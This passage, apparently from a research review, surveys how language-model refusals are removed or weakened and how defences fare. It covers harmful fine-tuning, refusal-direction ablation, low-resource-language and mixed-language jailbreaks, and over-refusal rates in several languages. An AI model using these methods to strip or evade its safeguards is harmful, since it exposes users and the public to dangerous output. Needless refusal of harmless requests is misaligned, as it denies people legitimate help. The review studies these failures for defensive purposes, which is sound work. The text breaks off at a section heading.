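Someone with the weights can train the model on harmful requests paired with answers, without having to find a refusal direction. Brugere and colleagues ran 100 steps of such training on Llama-3.2-1B. The harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence, and all seven defences ended within 0.07 of the undefended model. Against the worst weight edit, INSEP had held the score to 0.146, while the undefended model reached 0.832. The researchers left harmful fine-tuning out of their main benchmark partly because it didn't distinguish the defences,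 but for anyone releasing a model, this failure matters as much as the benchmark results.

Further training for an innocent purpose can also remove refusal by accident. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested look-alike characters, argue that standard refusals are easy to lose because they are a narrow special case of what the model writes. In replies to 1,000 ordinary requests, the most common five-word opening appeared about 1% of the time. In replies to 1,000 harmful requests, the most common one appeared over 20% of the time, and half of Llama-3-8B's replies began "I cannot provide information".

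The researchers trained models to answer harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed but unrelated sentence, or with a safe reply written for that request. The models learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and gave them to new harmful requests too. On this measure, learning to refuse looked much like learning to recite an arbitrary sentence.

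The individually written replies scored much lower, but the test measured how closely the model's wording matched the target. A model is unlikely to reproduce the exact wording of a reply it has never seen, so the lower score doesn't show that such replies are harder to learn. And if a model learns a kind of reply quickly, that doesn't prove it will forget it quickly.

A related measurement supports the idea that fixed refusals differ from what the model would otherwise write. For the same four harmful requests, the size of the training signal at the model's output layer was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary sentence and 7.3 for individually written replies. The model already gave the individually written replies a fairly high probability, so training had less to change.

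Zhang and colleagues tested forgetting by giving pretrained models safety training with 1,000 harmful and 9,000 ordinary requests, then training them on 10,000 ordinary instructions. They compared fixed refusals with their own method, NEST, whose replies explain why the particular request is harmful. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply before and after the ordinary training.

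| Model | Fixed refusals | NEST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |

NEST did better than fixed refusals on every model, both before and after further training, but it didn't always slow the loss of refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, harmful replies rose by 29.9 points with NEST and 25.6 with fixed refusals, so NEST finished ahead only because it began with fewer harmful replies. NEST most clearly helped preserve refusals when Llama-3-8B was trained further on mathematics problems. Refusals fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals.

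These models had little safety training to begin with, as their high starting rates show. But stronger initial refusal did not reliably survive further training either. A Mistral model trained on preferences gave harmful replies to 0.06% of requests at first, and to 75.4% after training on ordinary instructions. With NEST's version of preference training, the rate still rose from 0.19% to 71.3%.

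A simple classifier could still tell harmful from harmless requests with about 99.7% accuracy using activations from either the fixed-refusal or the NEST version of Llama-3-8B. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the classifier may have picked up on style or topic. However, Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to answer harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. Further training may mostly break the link between recognising harm and refusing, which would help explain why so little training is needed to remove refusal.

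Zhang et al. and Abu Shairah et al. tried longer, explanatory refusals while working on different problems. Both found some benefit, but neither has isolated the cause. NEST's replies are longer, more varied and closer to the model's usual language all at once. Within each model, replies that were more probable under the original model tended to accompany better retention (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67), but the correlation across all the pooled results was only 0.28.

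### Costlier removal or impossible removal?

A defence can make refusal harder to remove, forcing an attacker to search longer, retrain the model or learn more about how it works. It can also ensure that removing refusal damages the model's other abilities. The evidence supports the first effect for INSEP and, to a lesser extent, for AMRA. There is some evidence of both effects for extended refusal, since the standard edit mostly failed and also made two of the three models noticeably worse.

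Showing that refusal can't be removed would require establishing that no edit or retraining within a realistic budget could make the model produce harmful answers and remain useful. Testing a fixed list of attacks can't establish this, and Brugere and colleagues say that INSEP "is not an impossibility result against every attacker". Their own fine-tuning test is direct evidence against the claim that removal is impossible.

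An attacker will use the easiest method that works, so making weight edits harder helps only until retraining becomes the easier option. Retraining requires harmful examples and more computing power than a simple edit, which may deter casual users of automated tools. These requirements are unlikely to stop a capable group, and once that group shares a retrained copy, others can use it without doing any retraining themselves. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore assess what the model could do without its refusals.

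## Why do models refuse less in some languages and in mixed-language text?

Changing the language of a request requires no access to a model's weights. In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data. GPT-4 gave harmful answers 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026). Newer studies still find a gap in many models, but its size depends on the model, the language and what counts as a failure. Some models give harmful answers more often in high-resource languages.

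### How large is the gap?

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. It grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages each had more than 1%, seven medium-resource languages, such as Arabic and Hindi, each had 0.1 to 1%, and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each had less than 0.1%.

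On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. Between the high-resource and low-resource groups, the refusal rate fell from 85.6% to 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 83.5% to 32.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.5% to 70.3% for Gemma-2-9B. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still treated harmful and harmless requests differently, but much less reliably.

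A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without giving a harmful answer, and the difference is large for Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues found that it refused 20.8% of harmful requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, similarly counted 82.9% of its replies as compliant. But *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports unsafe replies to at most 8 of 75 harmful requests in Yoruba. Across Yoruba and four other languages, the total was 35 unsafe replies to 375 requests (9.3%), compared with none to 75 requests in English.

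The studies used different requests and different judges. In the last study, a small guard model labelled the replies and may have missed harmful content in Yoruba. The compliance figures may also include replies too confused to help anyone. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of partly translated requests, recommends interpreting refusal separately from unsafe compliance.

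Some models refuse too much outside English instead. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two models in 12 languages. One, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in XSTest in English but 69.5% in Turkish. The other refused unsafe requests about equally often in every language, but its over-refusal rate rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that attacks almost never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, but that the model refused many harmless requests in every language.

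The gap looks smaller in newer commercial models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models for safety from 0 to 1 on 670 English prompts and on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets, and the other twelve averaged 0.03 lower on the multilingual set. A quarter of that set was in English, so their average difference between English and the other three languages was about 0.04. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it was about 0.16. Four languages are too few to generalize about low-resource languages. Welo Data, a commercial data supplier, reports from a test in 79 languages that models which look safe in English often give unsafe answers in low-resource languages.

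Models that act through software tools show a less regular pattern. *Lumen-bench* (2026) compared 30 of them on identical scenarios, with a prompt that asked for ethical behaviour. Fourteen broke the rules more often in Hindi than in English, four did so less often and twelve did equally well in both. The results for Portuguese were similar, but the gap did not appear for every language or prompt. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) found no consistent effect of language in long conversations with three models, partly, it seems, because the models used their tools less competently outside English, so they tried to help with a harmful task but didn't complete it.

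A model that is bad at a language can look safe in ordinary conversation too. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the attack success rate for GPT-4o mini rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while the rate for Aya 101, an older multilingual model, fell by 35 percentage points. According to the paper, such a fall counts as better safety only if the model understood the requests.

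### Separating the language from the request

A failure rate for Swahili depends on the model, the chosen requests, the quality of the translation and Swahili itself. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these influences with item response theory, a statistical method that test designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the models are the students, the requests are the questions, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe reply is

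P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The terms are:

- θ, how safe the model is in general
- δ, how much safer or less safe this model is in the language than in English
- β, how hard the request is to handle safely in English
- γ, the difficulty that the language adds to every request
- τ, any further difficulty of this particular request in this language
- α, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

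In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. If α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0, the chance of a safe reply in English is σ(2), or 88%. In a language with a γ of 0.5, it falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If a request also has a τ of 1.5 in that language, perhaps because a key word is ambiguous, its chance falls to σ(0), or 50%.

The replies alone can't determine these values, because adding 0.3 to γ and subtracting 0.3 from every τ leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore picked the 40 of their 315 requests that behaved most alike in English and the other languages, and assumed that τ was almost zero for those. For the rest, the method keeps τ near zero unless the data clearly support a larger value.

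The name "cross-lingual safety gap" is too broad for τ. If safety training had left out Swahili and every request in Swahili became harder to refuse by the same amount, the effect would show up in γ or δ, and τ would stay at zero. Developers can use a large τ to find specific requests that go wrong in a given language, but a small τ doesn't show that the model is as safe in that language as in English.

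Zhang, Patel and colleagues collected ten replies to each request in ten languages from 61 configurations of closed models, about 1.9 million replies in total. In Javanese, 44% of the requests outside the set of 40 were harder than in English, even after allowing for the language's general effect. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Replies in low-resource languages also varied more from one try to the next, so a test with one reply per request gives noisier results in those languages.

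Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The study tested 16 models at several settings for how random their replies are, so some of these 22 configurations are the same model at different settings. The 22 comprise all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones, and two of the five Claude ones. The difference was large for Grok, which gave unsafe replies 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The DeepSeek configurations gave unsafe replies only about 3% of the time overall, so their differences between languages were small.

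Misunderstanding doesn't explain Grok's results. Only 2.2% of its replies showed that it hadn't understood the request, and correcting for them left its failure rate in English 6 to 9 points above the rates in low-resource languages. The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of requests. Compared with the first set, eight fewer Grok configurations showed it, and eight GPT configurations showed it for the first time, so the choice of requests evidently affects which models do worse in English. Nobody has yet explained the reversal. The activations of open models might help, but the study didn't include any open models.

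### How much of the gap comes from translation?

Most multilingual tests use requests translated from English. A bad translation can make a harmful request harmless, so a helpful reply may look like a failure to refuse. In the set used by Zhang, Patel and colleagues, the translation into one language turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car".

Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, even though the dataset's creators had described its translations as native. Translations with low ratings had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. But bad translations were so rare that automatic measures of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ over the whole set. Mistranslation therefore seems to account for some of the most extreme cases but not most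 of the differences between languages.

Accurate translations can also change how a request comes across. The native speakers looked at 30 requests that had perfect ratings but an extreme τ. In 12, they found a concept foreign to the other culture or a change in tone, such as wording that seemed less threatening. The sample was small and chosen for its extreme values, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

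The English originals also have faults. A language model rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing such a request counts as safe behavior when it should count as over-refusal.

### The same refusal direction in many languages

The fall in refusals that Aziz and colleagues measured is too large for translation errors alone to explain, so part of the cause must lie in the models. Wang and colleagues found that models largely use the same refusal mechanism across 14 languages. This is evidence against the explanation that each language has its own mechanism and that the mechanisms for low-resource languages are weak.

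Ablating a refusal direction computed from English requests sharply increased every model's compliance with harmful requests in each of the other languages. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma-2-9B already complied 57% of the time, ablation raised the rate to 87%. Ablating directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests had much the same effect, with compliance near or above 90% in most cases. The directions for different languages were also nearly parallel.

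Yoruba was the only one of the 14 languages with very little training text, according to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026). This later study added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and found that refusal directions transferred unevenly between languages. How well a direction worked in other languages depended on how well the model's safety training worked in the language the direction came from. This makes sense because if a model rarely refuses harmful requests in Bashkir, the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless Bashkir requests contains little of what produces refusal.

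If the direction is shared, something else must explain why refusal fails. Wang and colleagues proposed that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares the average distance a from an activation to others in its own group with the average distance b to the other group:

(b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. English had the highest score in all three models, but the scores for other languages fit the explanation poorly.

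| Model | Separation, Chinese | Separation, Yoruba | Harmful requests answered, Chinese | Harmful requests answered, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 0.32 | 11.9% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 14.9% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.28 | 0.23 | 3.1% | 56.6% |

In Llama and Qwen, harmful and harmless requests were further apart in Yoruba than in Chinese, yet the models answered five to seven times as many harmful requests in Yoruba. Only Gemma shows the expected pattern. The silhouette score also stays the same if both groups move together, so it would not detect a refusal signal that was weaker by the same amount for every Yoruba request, harmful or harmless.

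### Harm that scores too low to trigger refusal

Aziz and colleagues found evidence of such a shift. They averaged the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests over the ten high-resource languages, then scored each activation's harmfulness by its projection onto the resulting direction, r̂·x. Ablating this direction in the middle layers cut refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects refusal.

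They then checked whether the score still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the model rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average than those in high-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model normally refuses.

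A made-up example shows how large the effect of a shift can be. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 2, and the scores for harmless and harmful requests each follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. In English, harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones 4. In another language, the averages are −1.5 and 1.5.

| Language and threshold | AUC | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
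|---|---|---|---|
| English, threshold 2 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Other language, threshold 2 | 0.983 | 30.9% | 0.02% |
| Other language, threshold 0 | 0.983 | 93.3% | 6.7% |

The model still ranks requests almost perfectly in the other language, but it refuses fewer than a third of the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 0 fixes most of the problem but doesn't fully restore the English results, because the averages are now 3 apart instead of 4. Weaker separation and a downward shift can occur together, and in this example the shift causes far more of the missed refusals. If the averages had moved closer together without shifting down overall, to 0.5 and 3.5, the original threshold would still have caught 93.3% of harmful requests.

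The results of adding the direction to the activations support this account. Doing so restored many refusals in low-resource languages, which needed a larger addition than high-resource languages to reach their highest refusal rate.

The high AUC values are weaker evidence that the models recognise harm. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the score may partly reflect topic or style. A ten-dimensional version of the classifier, tested on other collections, did well for Gemma but much worse for Llama. With no examples from the new collections, its balanced accuracy in Llama was 65.3% on one and 56.0% on another (guessing would give 50%). The direction is a difference in means, so it may also mix recognising harm with deciding to refuse.

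The paper concludes that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. This claim is more modest and better supported than the paper's title, which rules out failures of representation.

### Correcting the score with a few examples

If the signal is present but too low, a developer might correct it without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier, or gate, that does this in three steps:

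1. Take the harmfulness directions of the ten high-resource languages and use them to reduce each activation to ten numbers.
2. Train a simple classifier on those numbers, and set its threshold with the help of 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language.
3. When the gate classifies a request as harmful, add the shared direction to the activations. When it classifies the request as harmless, ablate the direction.

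They measured success by selectivity, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused. Averaged over the three models and six low-resource languages, the gate scored 54.5, compared with 34.0 for the unmodified models. Two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, scored 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data, so neither improved on the unmodified models. AdaSteer scored low because it made the models refuse more than half of all harmless requests.

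On average, the gate raised the refusal rate from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones. The results varied widely between models, as their selectivity scores show.

| Model | No gate | Gate without examples in the target language | Gate with 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

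For Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came from data in high-resource languages alone. For Llama, the gate worsened results until it had examples in the target language. With the gate, Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful requests in Yoruba, but also 48.6% of harmless ones. In Amharic, it still refused only 32.2% of harmful requests.

The harmful requests that still got through did so for different reasons in each model. In Gemma, the gate had classified 93.7% of them as harmless, so a better classifier would probably help. In Qwen, the gate had correctly flagged 67.8% of them and added the direction, but the model answered anyway. A score that is too low can't explain those failures, because the gate had already raised it. Llama's failures were split almost evenly between the two causes.

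Aziz and colleagues also report that the gate didn't reduce the models' general ability, based on a multilingual version of MMLU. In four of the low-resource languages, the models scored between 23% and 35% both with and without the gate. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Models that score this close to guessing have little ability left to lose, and the test would miss most kinds of damage.

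The gate adds only about 1 to 2% to a model's response time. But it needs access to the model's activations, and the researchers tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and on plainly worded requests. They present it mainly as a way to diagnose failures, and say it doesn't replace multilingual safety training.

### Mixing languages in one request

Many multilingual people mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Lemofouet and colleagues cite experiments by Song and colleagues (2025) in which mixed-language requests got past GPT-3.5's refusals up to 67.2% of the time and GPT-4's up to 40.3%. Both models are old. Without results for the same requests in a single language, these figures also don't show how much the mixing itself contributed. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* recommends comparing requests that describe the same behaviour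 and have the same number of translated passages, and reporting how much of the text was translated.

The most detailed recent measurements come from models that take spoken requests. These models give unsafe replies more often outside English, even when each request is in a single language. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight such systems in five languages and found unsafe replies 5.1% of the time in English and 10.0% in the other languages.

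In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) translated 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They then had GPT-4o mix each pair of languages by replacing about half of the words, and turned the results into synthetic speech. Native speakers checked the output. A language model sorted the replies of nine audio models into refusals, harmful answers and deflections, which neither refuse nor address the request. The table gives averages over the nine models for the harmful requests.

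| Spoken request | Refused | Deflected | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English mixed with another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Mixing English with another language barely changed the rate of harmful answers. Mixing two languages other than English lowered refusals by 11.8 points, but more of these became deflections (7.3 points) than harmful answers (4.5 points). Harmful answers fell from 24.8% to 10.7% in one older model, SALMoNN, but rose from 15.3% to 22.2% among the other eight.

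Some of this rise may not be due to mixing, because the single-language average includes English, usually the safest language in the test, while the pairs in the last row contain no English. Comparing those pairs with French, German, Italian and Spanish on their own would isolate the effect of mixing. The judge was also least reliable on these pairs, agreeing with human labels on 76.7% of a sample. Most disagreements were about whether a reply was a deflection or a harmful answer, so the fall in refusals is better established than the rise in harmful answers.

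The models evidently understood mixed speech less well. When harmless requests mixed two languages other than English, the models answered 55.7% of them, down from 70.9% in a single language, and deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. But misunderstanding alone should make harmful answers rarer, because a model needs to understand a request to give relevant help with it. Harmful answers became more common instead, so Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that refusal itself had weakened.

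That argument is stronger evidence against complete misunderstanding than against partial misunderstanding. A model could follow the topic of a mixed request well enough to answer it but miss the phrase that reveals its purpose. However, comparisons between models make it unlikely that partial misunderstanding is the whole explanation. Voxtral solved 72.9% of spoken mathematics problems and dealt correctly with 68.5% of harmless requests in two languages other than English, yet it gave harmful answers to 49.8% of the matching harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97.9% of the problems and gave harmful answers to 7.9% of the same harmful requests.

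Ceccatelli and colleagues also tried instructing the models to restate an unclear request in English and check its intent before replying, but this did not work well. GPT-4o's refusals of harmful requests rose only from 86.6% to 88.2%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose from 10.8% to 89.3%. The researchers suggest safety training on mixed-language and non-English speech instead.

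## Does training on more languages and on mixed-language text close the gap?

Safety training in more languages reduces harmful answers, including in languages that the training left out. Studies from 2026 disagree about how many languages the training needs, and most of them measure harmful answers more carefully than over-refusal. There is much less direct evidence about training on mixed-language text.

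### A corpus built from templates

Translating safety data is hard because a model with safety training often refuses to translate a harmful request. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes a way around this. A language model replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labelled blanks, translates the remaining template, which is harmless by itself, and fills the blanks directly in the new language. Depending on the words it fills in, the result is either a harmful request or a matching harmless one that a model should answer. Other language models check the results.

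The researchers expanded 2,500 English requests into 44 languages and set aside 500 of them, with all their variants, for testing. A separate test set covers 60 languages, including 16 that are not in the training data. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, then applied direct preference optimisation to replies sampled from each fine-tuned model. For Apertus, a Swiss open model, 53,184 of the 58,272 preference pairs concerned harmless requests, so this stage mainly taught the model not to refuse them.

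The table gives each model's results before training, after fine-tuning and after preference training. The first two columns are averages over the non-English languages in the separate test set.

| Model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 50.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.8% → 72.4% |
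| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 75.6% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 67.9% → 68.5% |

Fine-tuning sharply reduced harmful answers in three of the four models, but it made over-refusal about ten times as common in Olmo and three times as common in Llama. Preference training reversed nearly all of this increase in Llama but only a third of it in Olmo. Over-refusal rose even though the fine-tuning data was close to the remedy that Xue and colleagues proposed for it: harmless requests had more weight than harmful ones, and many of the harmless requests shared a template with a harmful one. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked, compared with 91% of the harmful ones.

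The safety data may not be the main cause of the loss in mathematics. When the researchers trained pretrained models on the safety data alone, the mathematics score barely changed for Llama (56.0% to 56.3%) and rose for Olmo (75.4% to 80.8%). It fell for the older Apertus (49.9% to 44.7%). In the main experiment, general instructions supplied 73.5% of the training signal. Training on them probably overwrote some of what the models had learned from the developers' own, better instruction training.

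The gains carried over to the 16 languages left out of training. For Llama, the attack success rate fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the trained languages and from 16.0% to 2.1% in the others. For Apertus-8B, it fell from 10.2% to 1.1% and from 11.0% to 2.3%. Several untrained languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian, for example, is closely related to Croatian and Serbian. But Basque and Georgian have no such relatives, and the rate for Apertus still fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque and from 13.7% to 1.3% in Georgian.

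Some languages did worse than these averages. In Hausa, which was not in the training data, the rate for Apertus fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%. The rate for Olmo in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was in the training data. Olmo may at first have been too weak in Amharic to give harmful help, and then improved at the language faster than it learned to refuse in it, but nobody has tested this.

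The exact rates also depend on the judge. On a sample of replies to harmful requests, two other judges agreed with the main one 71% and 74% of the time. The full training reduced harmful answers in the two models checked, according to all three judges' ratings.

### One language or many?

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) compared different training mixes in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. This comparison helps show how many languages the training needs, which good results in untrained languages don't show. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages and pairs each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. They took two Llama models whose refusal others had removed by ablation and used direct preference optimisation to restore it. The table shows attack success rates averaged over all 12 languages, with 1,400 test requests per language.

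| Training data | Training pairs | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| All languages except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% |

For the 70B model, training on all 12 languages clearly worked best. English-only training left attack success rates of 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12. The paper calls the full mix best for the 8B model too, but its figures show that English alone did slightly better. The full mix also contained twelve times as many examples as the English set, so the 70B result could be partly due to the amount of data rather than the number of languages.

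The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, using the same number of pairs for each to make the comparison fairer. The average attack success rate across the 12 languages was 2.5% after training on English, 3.5% after French and 20.8% after Latvian. Even in Latvian, attacks succeeded less often after English training (6.2%) than after Latvian training (8.1%). These results fit Wang and colleagues' finding that models use largely the same refusal mechanism in many languages. They also suggest that training works best in a language the model already handles well.

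However, English-only training often made the 8B model reply in the wrong language. The share of replies in the user's language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English still counts as safe, but it is less useful to someone who wrote in Slovak.

Every RefusEU training pair rewards a refusal, so over-refusal is a particular concern. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that a publicly released 8B Llama trained on RefusEU gave no harmful answers when tested in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which are not in RefusEU. The training may have transferred very well to these languages, or the model may tend to refuse everything. Krasnodębska and colleagues checked general knowledge, which barely changed, and the fluency of replies to everyday requests. Neither check would show whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

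### Safety training without written answers

Good refusals and helpful answers are hard to obtain in languages with few speakers online. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, do without them by training a model to imitate its own behaviour in English. They use two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student receives, for example, a harmful request in Bengali. The teacher receives the same request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.

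If x is the request, e its English version, c the instruction and y₁, y₂ and so on the tokens of a reply, training minimises the average over the reply of

wₜ KL( p(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p₀(· | x, e, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ).

Here p gives the student's next-token probabilities and p₀ the teacher's. The teacher's parameters stay fixed. Before scaling, the weight wₜ is the teacher's certainty about the next token multiplied by one minus the probability the student gives the teacher's preferred token. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives that token a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the student gives it 0.95 instead, the weight is only 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on the points where the teacher would clearly refuse and the student would not.

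The researchers trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them on those languages and six others. For Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. The rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese, two languages not used in this training.

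The best rival method for Llama-3-8B reached an average of 6.1%, but it cut the model's score on a multilingual version of MMLU from 48.2% to 22.9%, about what guessing would give. MPO, an earlier multilingual method, reached 11.8% and is a fairer comparison because it preserved the model's general ability. Self-distillation left the MMLU score unchanged and slightly improved performance on multilingual mathematics, but these tests can't detect over-refusal.

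The results for Qwen-3-8B were weaker. The best average attack success rate was 9.9%, down from 21.7%, and the rate in Javanese fell only from 19.7% to between 16.8% and 17.5%, depending on whether the student or the teacher wrote the training replies. In Swahili, the rate was still 63.8% after training, but this overstates the danger because 57.1 points of it came from invalid replies, which the researchers counted as successful attacks. Only 6.7 points came from unsafe replies. The model reasoned safely in English and then failed to write a proper reply in Swahili, so it needed better Swahili more than further safety training.

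The method depends on good behaviour in English and on accurate translations of the requests. Giving the teacher both the English request and the instruction worked better than giving it either alone. Llama's average rate was 7.0% with only the English request and 8.0% with only the instruction. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal to copy was worse still, at 11.6%, and severely damaged the model's general ability.

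### Training only the shared parts of the network

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tried to find the parts of a model that produce refusal in several languages and train only those. They began with neurons (single units inside the MLPs) that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for answering ordinary ones. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one changed the other. They called these links safety pathways and compared the English pathways with those for nine other languages.

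The pathways that other languages shared with English affected refusal. Replacing the activations along these pathways with their averages on harmless requests raised the attack success rate on one test from 31.4% to 52.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways left it nearly unchanged, at 31.2%.

They then trained the models on harmful requests and safe replies, both translated from English, but changed only the weights attached to the English safety pathways, which are less than 1% of each model's weights. Averaged over five languages on MultiJail, the attack success rate fell from 12.3% to 2.3% for Gemma-2-9B and from 34.9% to 4.6% for Llama. The next-best method, which trains shared safety neurons without considering the links between them, lowered the rates to 3.3% and 5.3%. The difference on Llama is about 11 of 1,575 replies, which is weak evidence that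 the links matter.

A comparison with random pathways separates the effect of the data from the effect of choosing which pathways to train. On a somewhat different set of languages, training the chosen pathways reduced Llama's rate from 31.9% to 5.0%, and training an equal number of random ones reduced it to 9.0%, so most of the benefit for Llama came from the multilingual data. The choice of pathways mattered much more for Gemma, whose rate fell from 10.9% to 2.5% with the chosen pathways but only to 9.6% with random ones. The results for a third model, Qwen3-8B, are hard to interpret because two tables give the same final rate but different starting rates, 15.2% and 28.1%.

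The researchers also left one language at a time out of Gemma's training and tested the model on that language. Averaged over the five languages, the MultiJail rate fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Only Afrikaans improved proportionally less than Bengali, whose rate fell from 13.0% to 7.3%.

Results from different studies can't be ranked against each other, even on the same test. Miao and colleagues report that the original Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 14.6% of MultiJail's English requests, while *How I Aligned Your Model* reports 1.6%. This ninefold difference is larger than the gap between most of the training methods, and most of it may be due to the studies using different judges.

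### Training on mixed-language text

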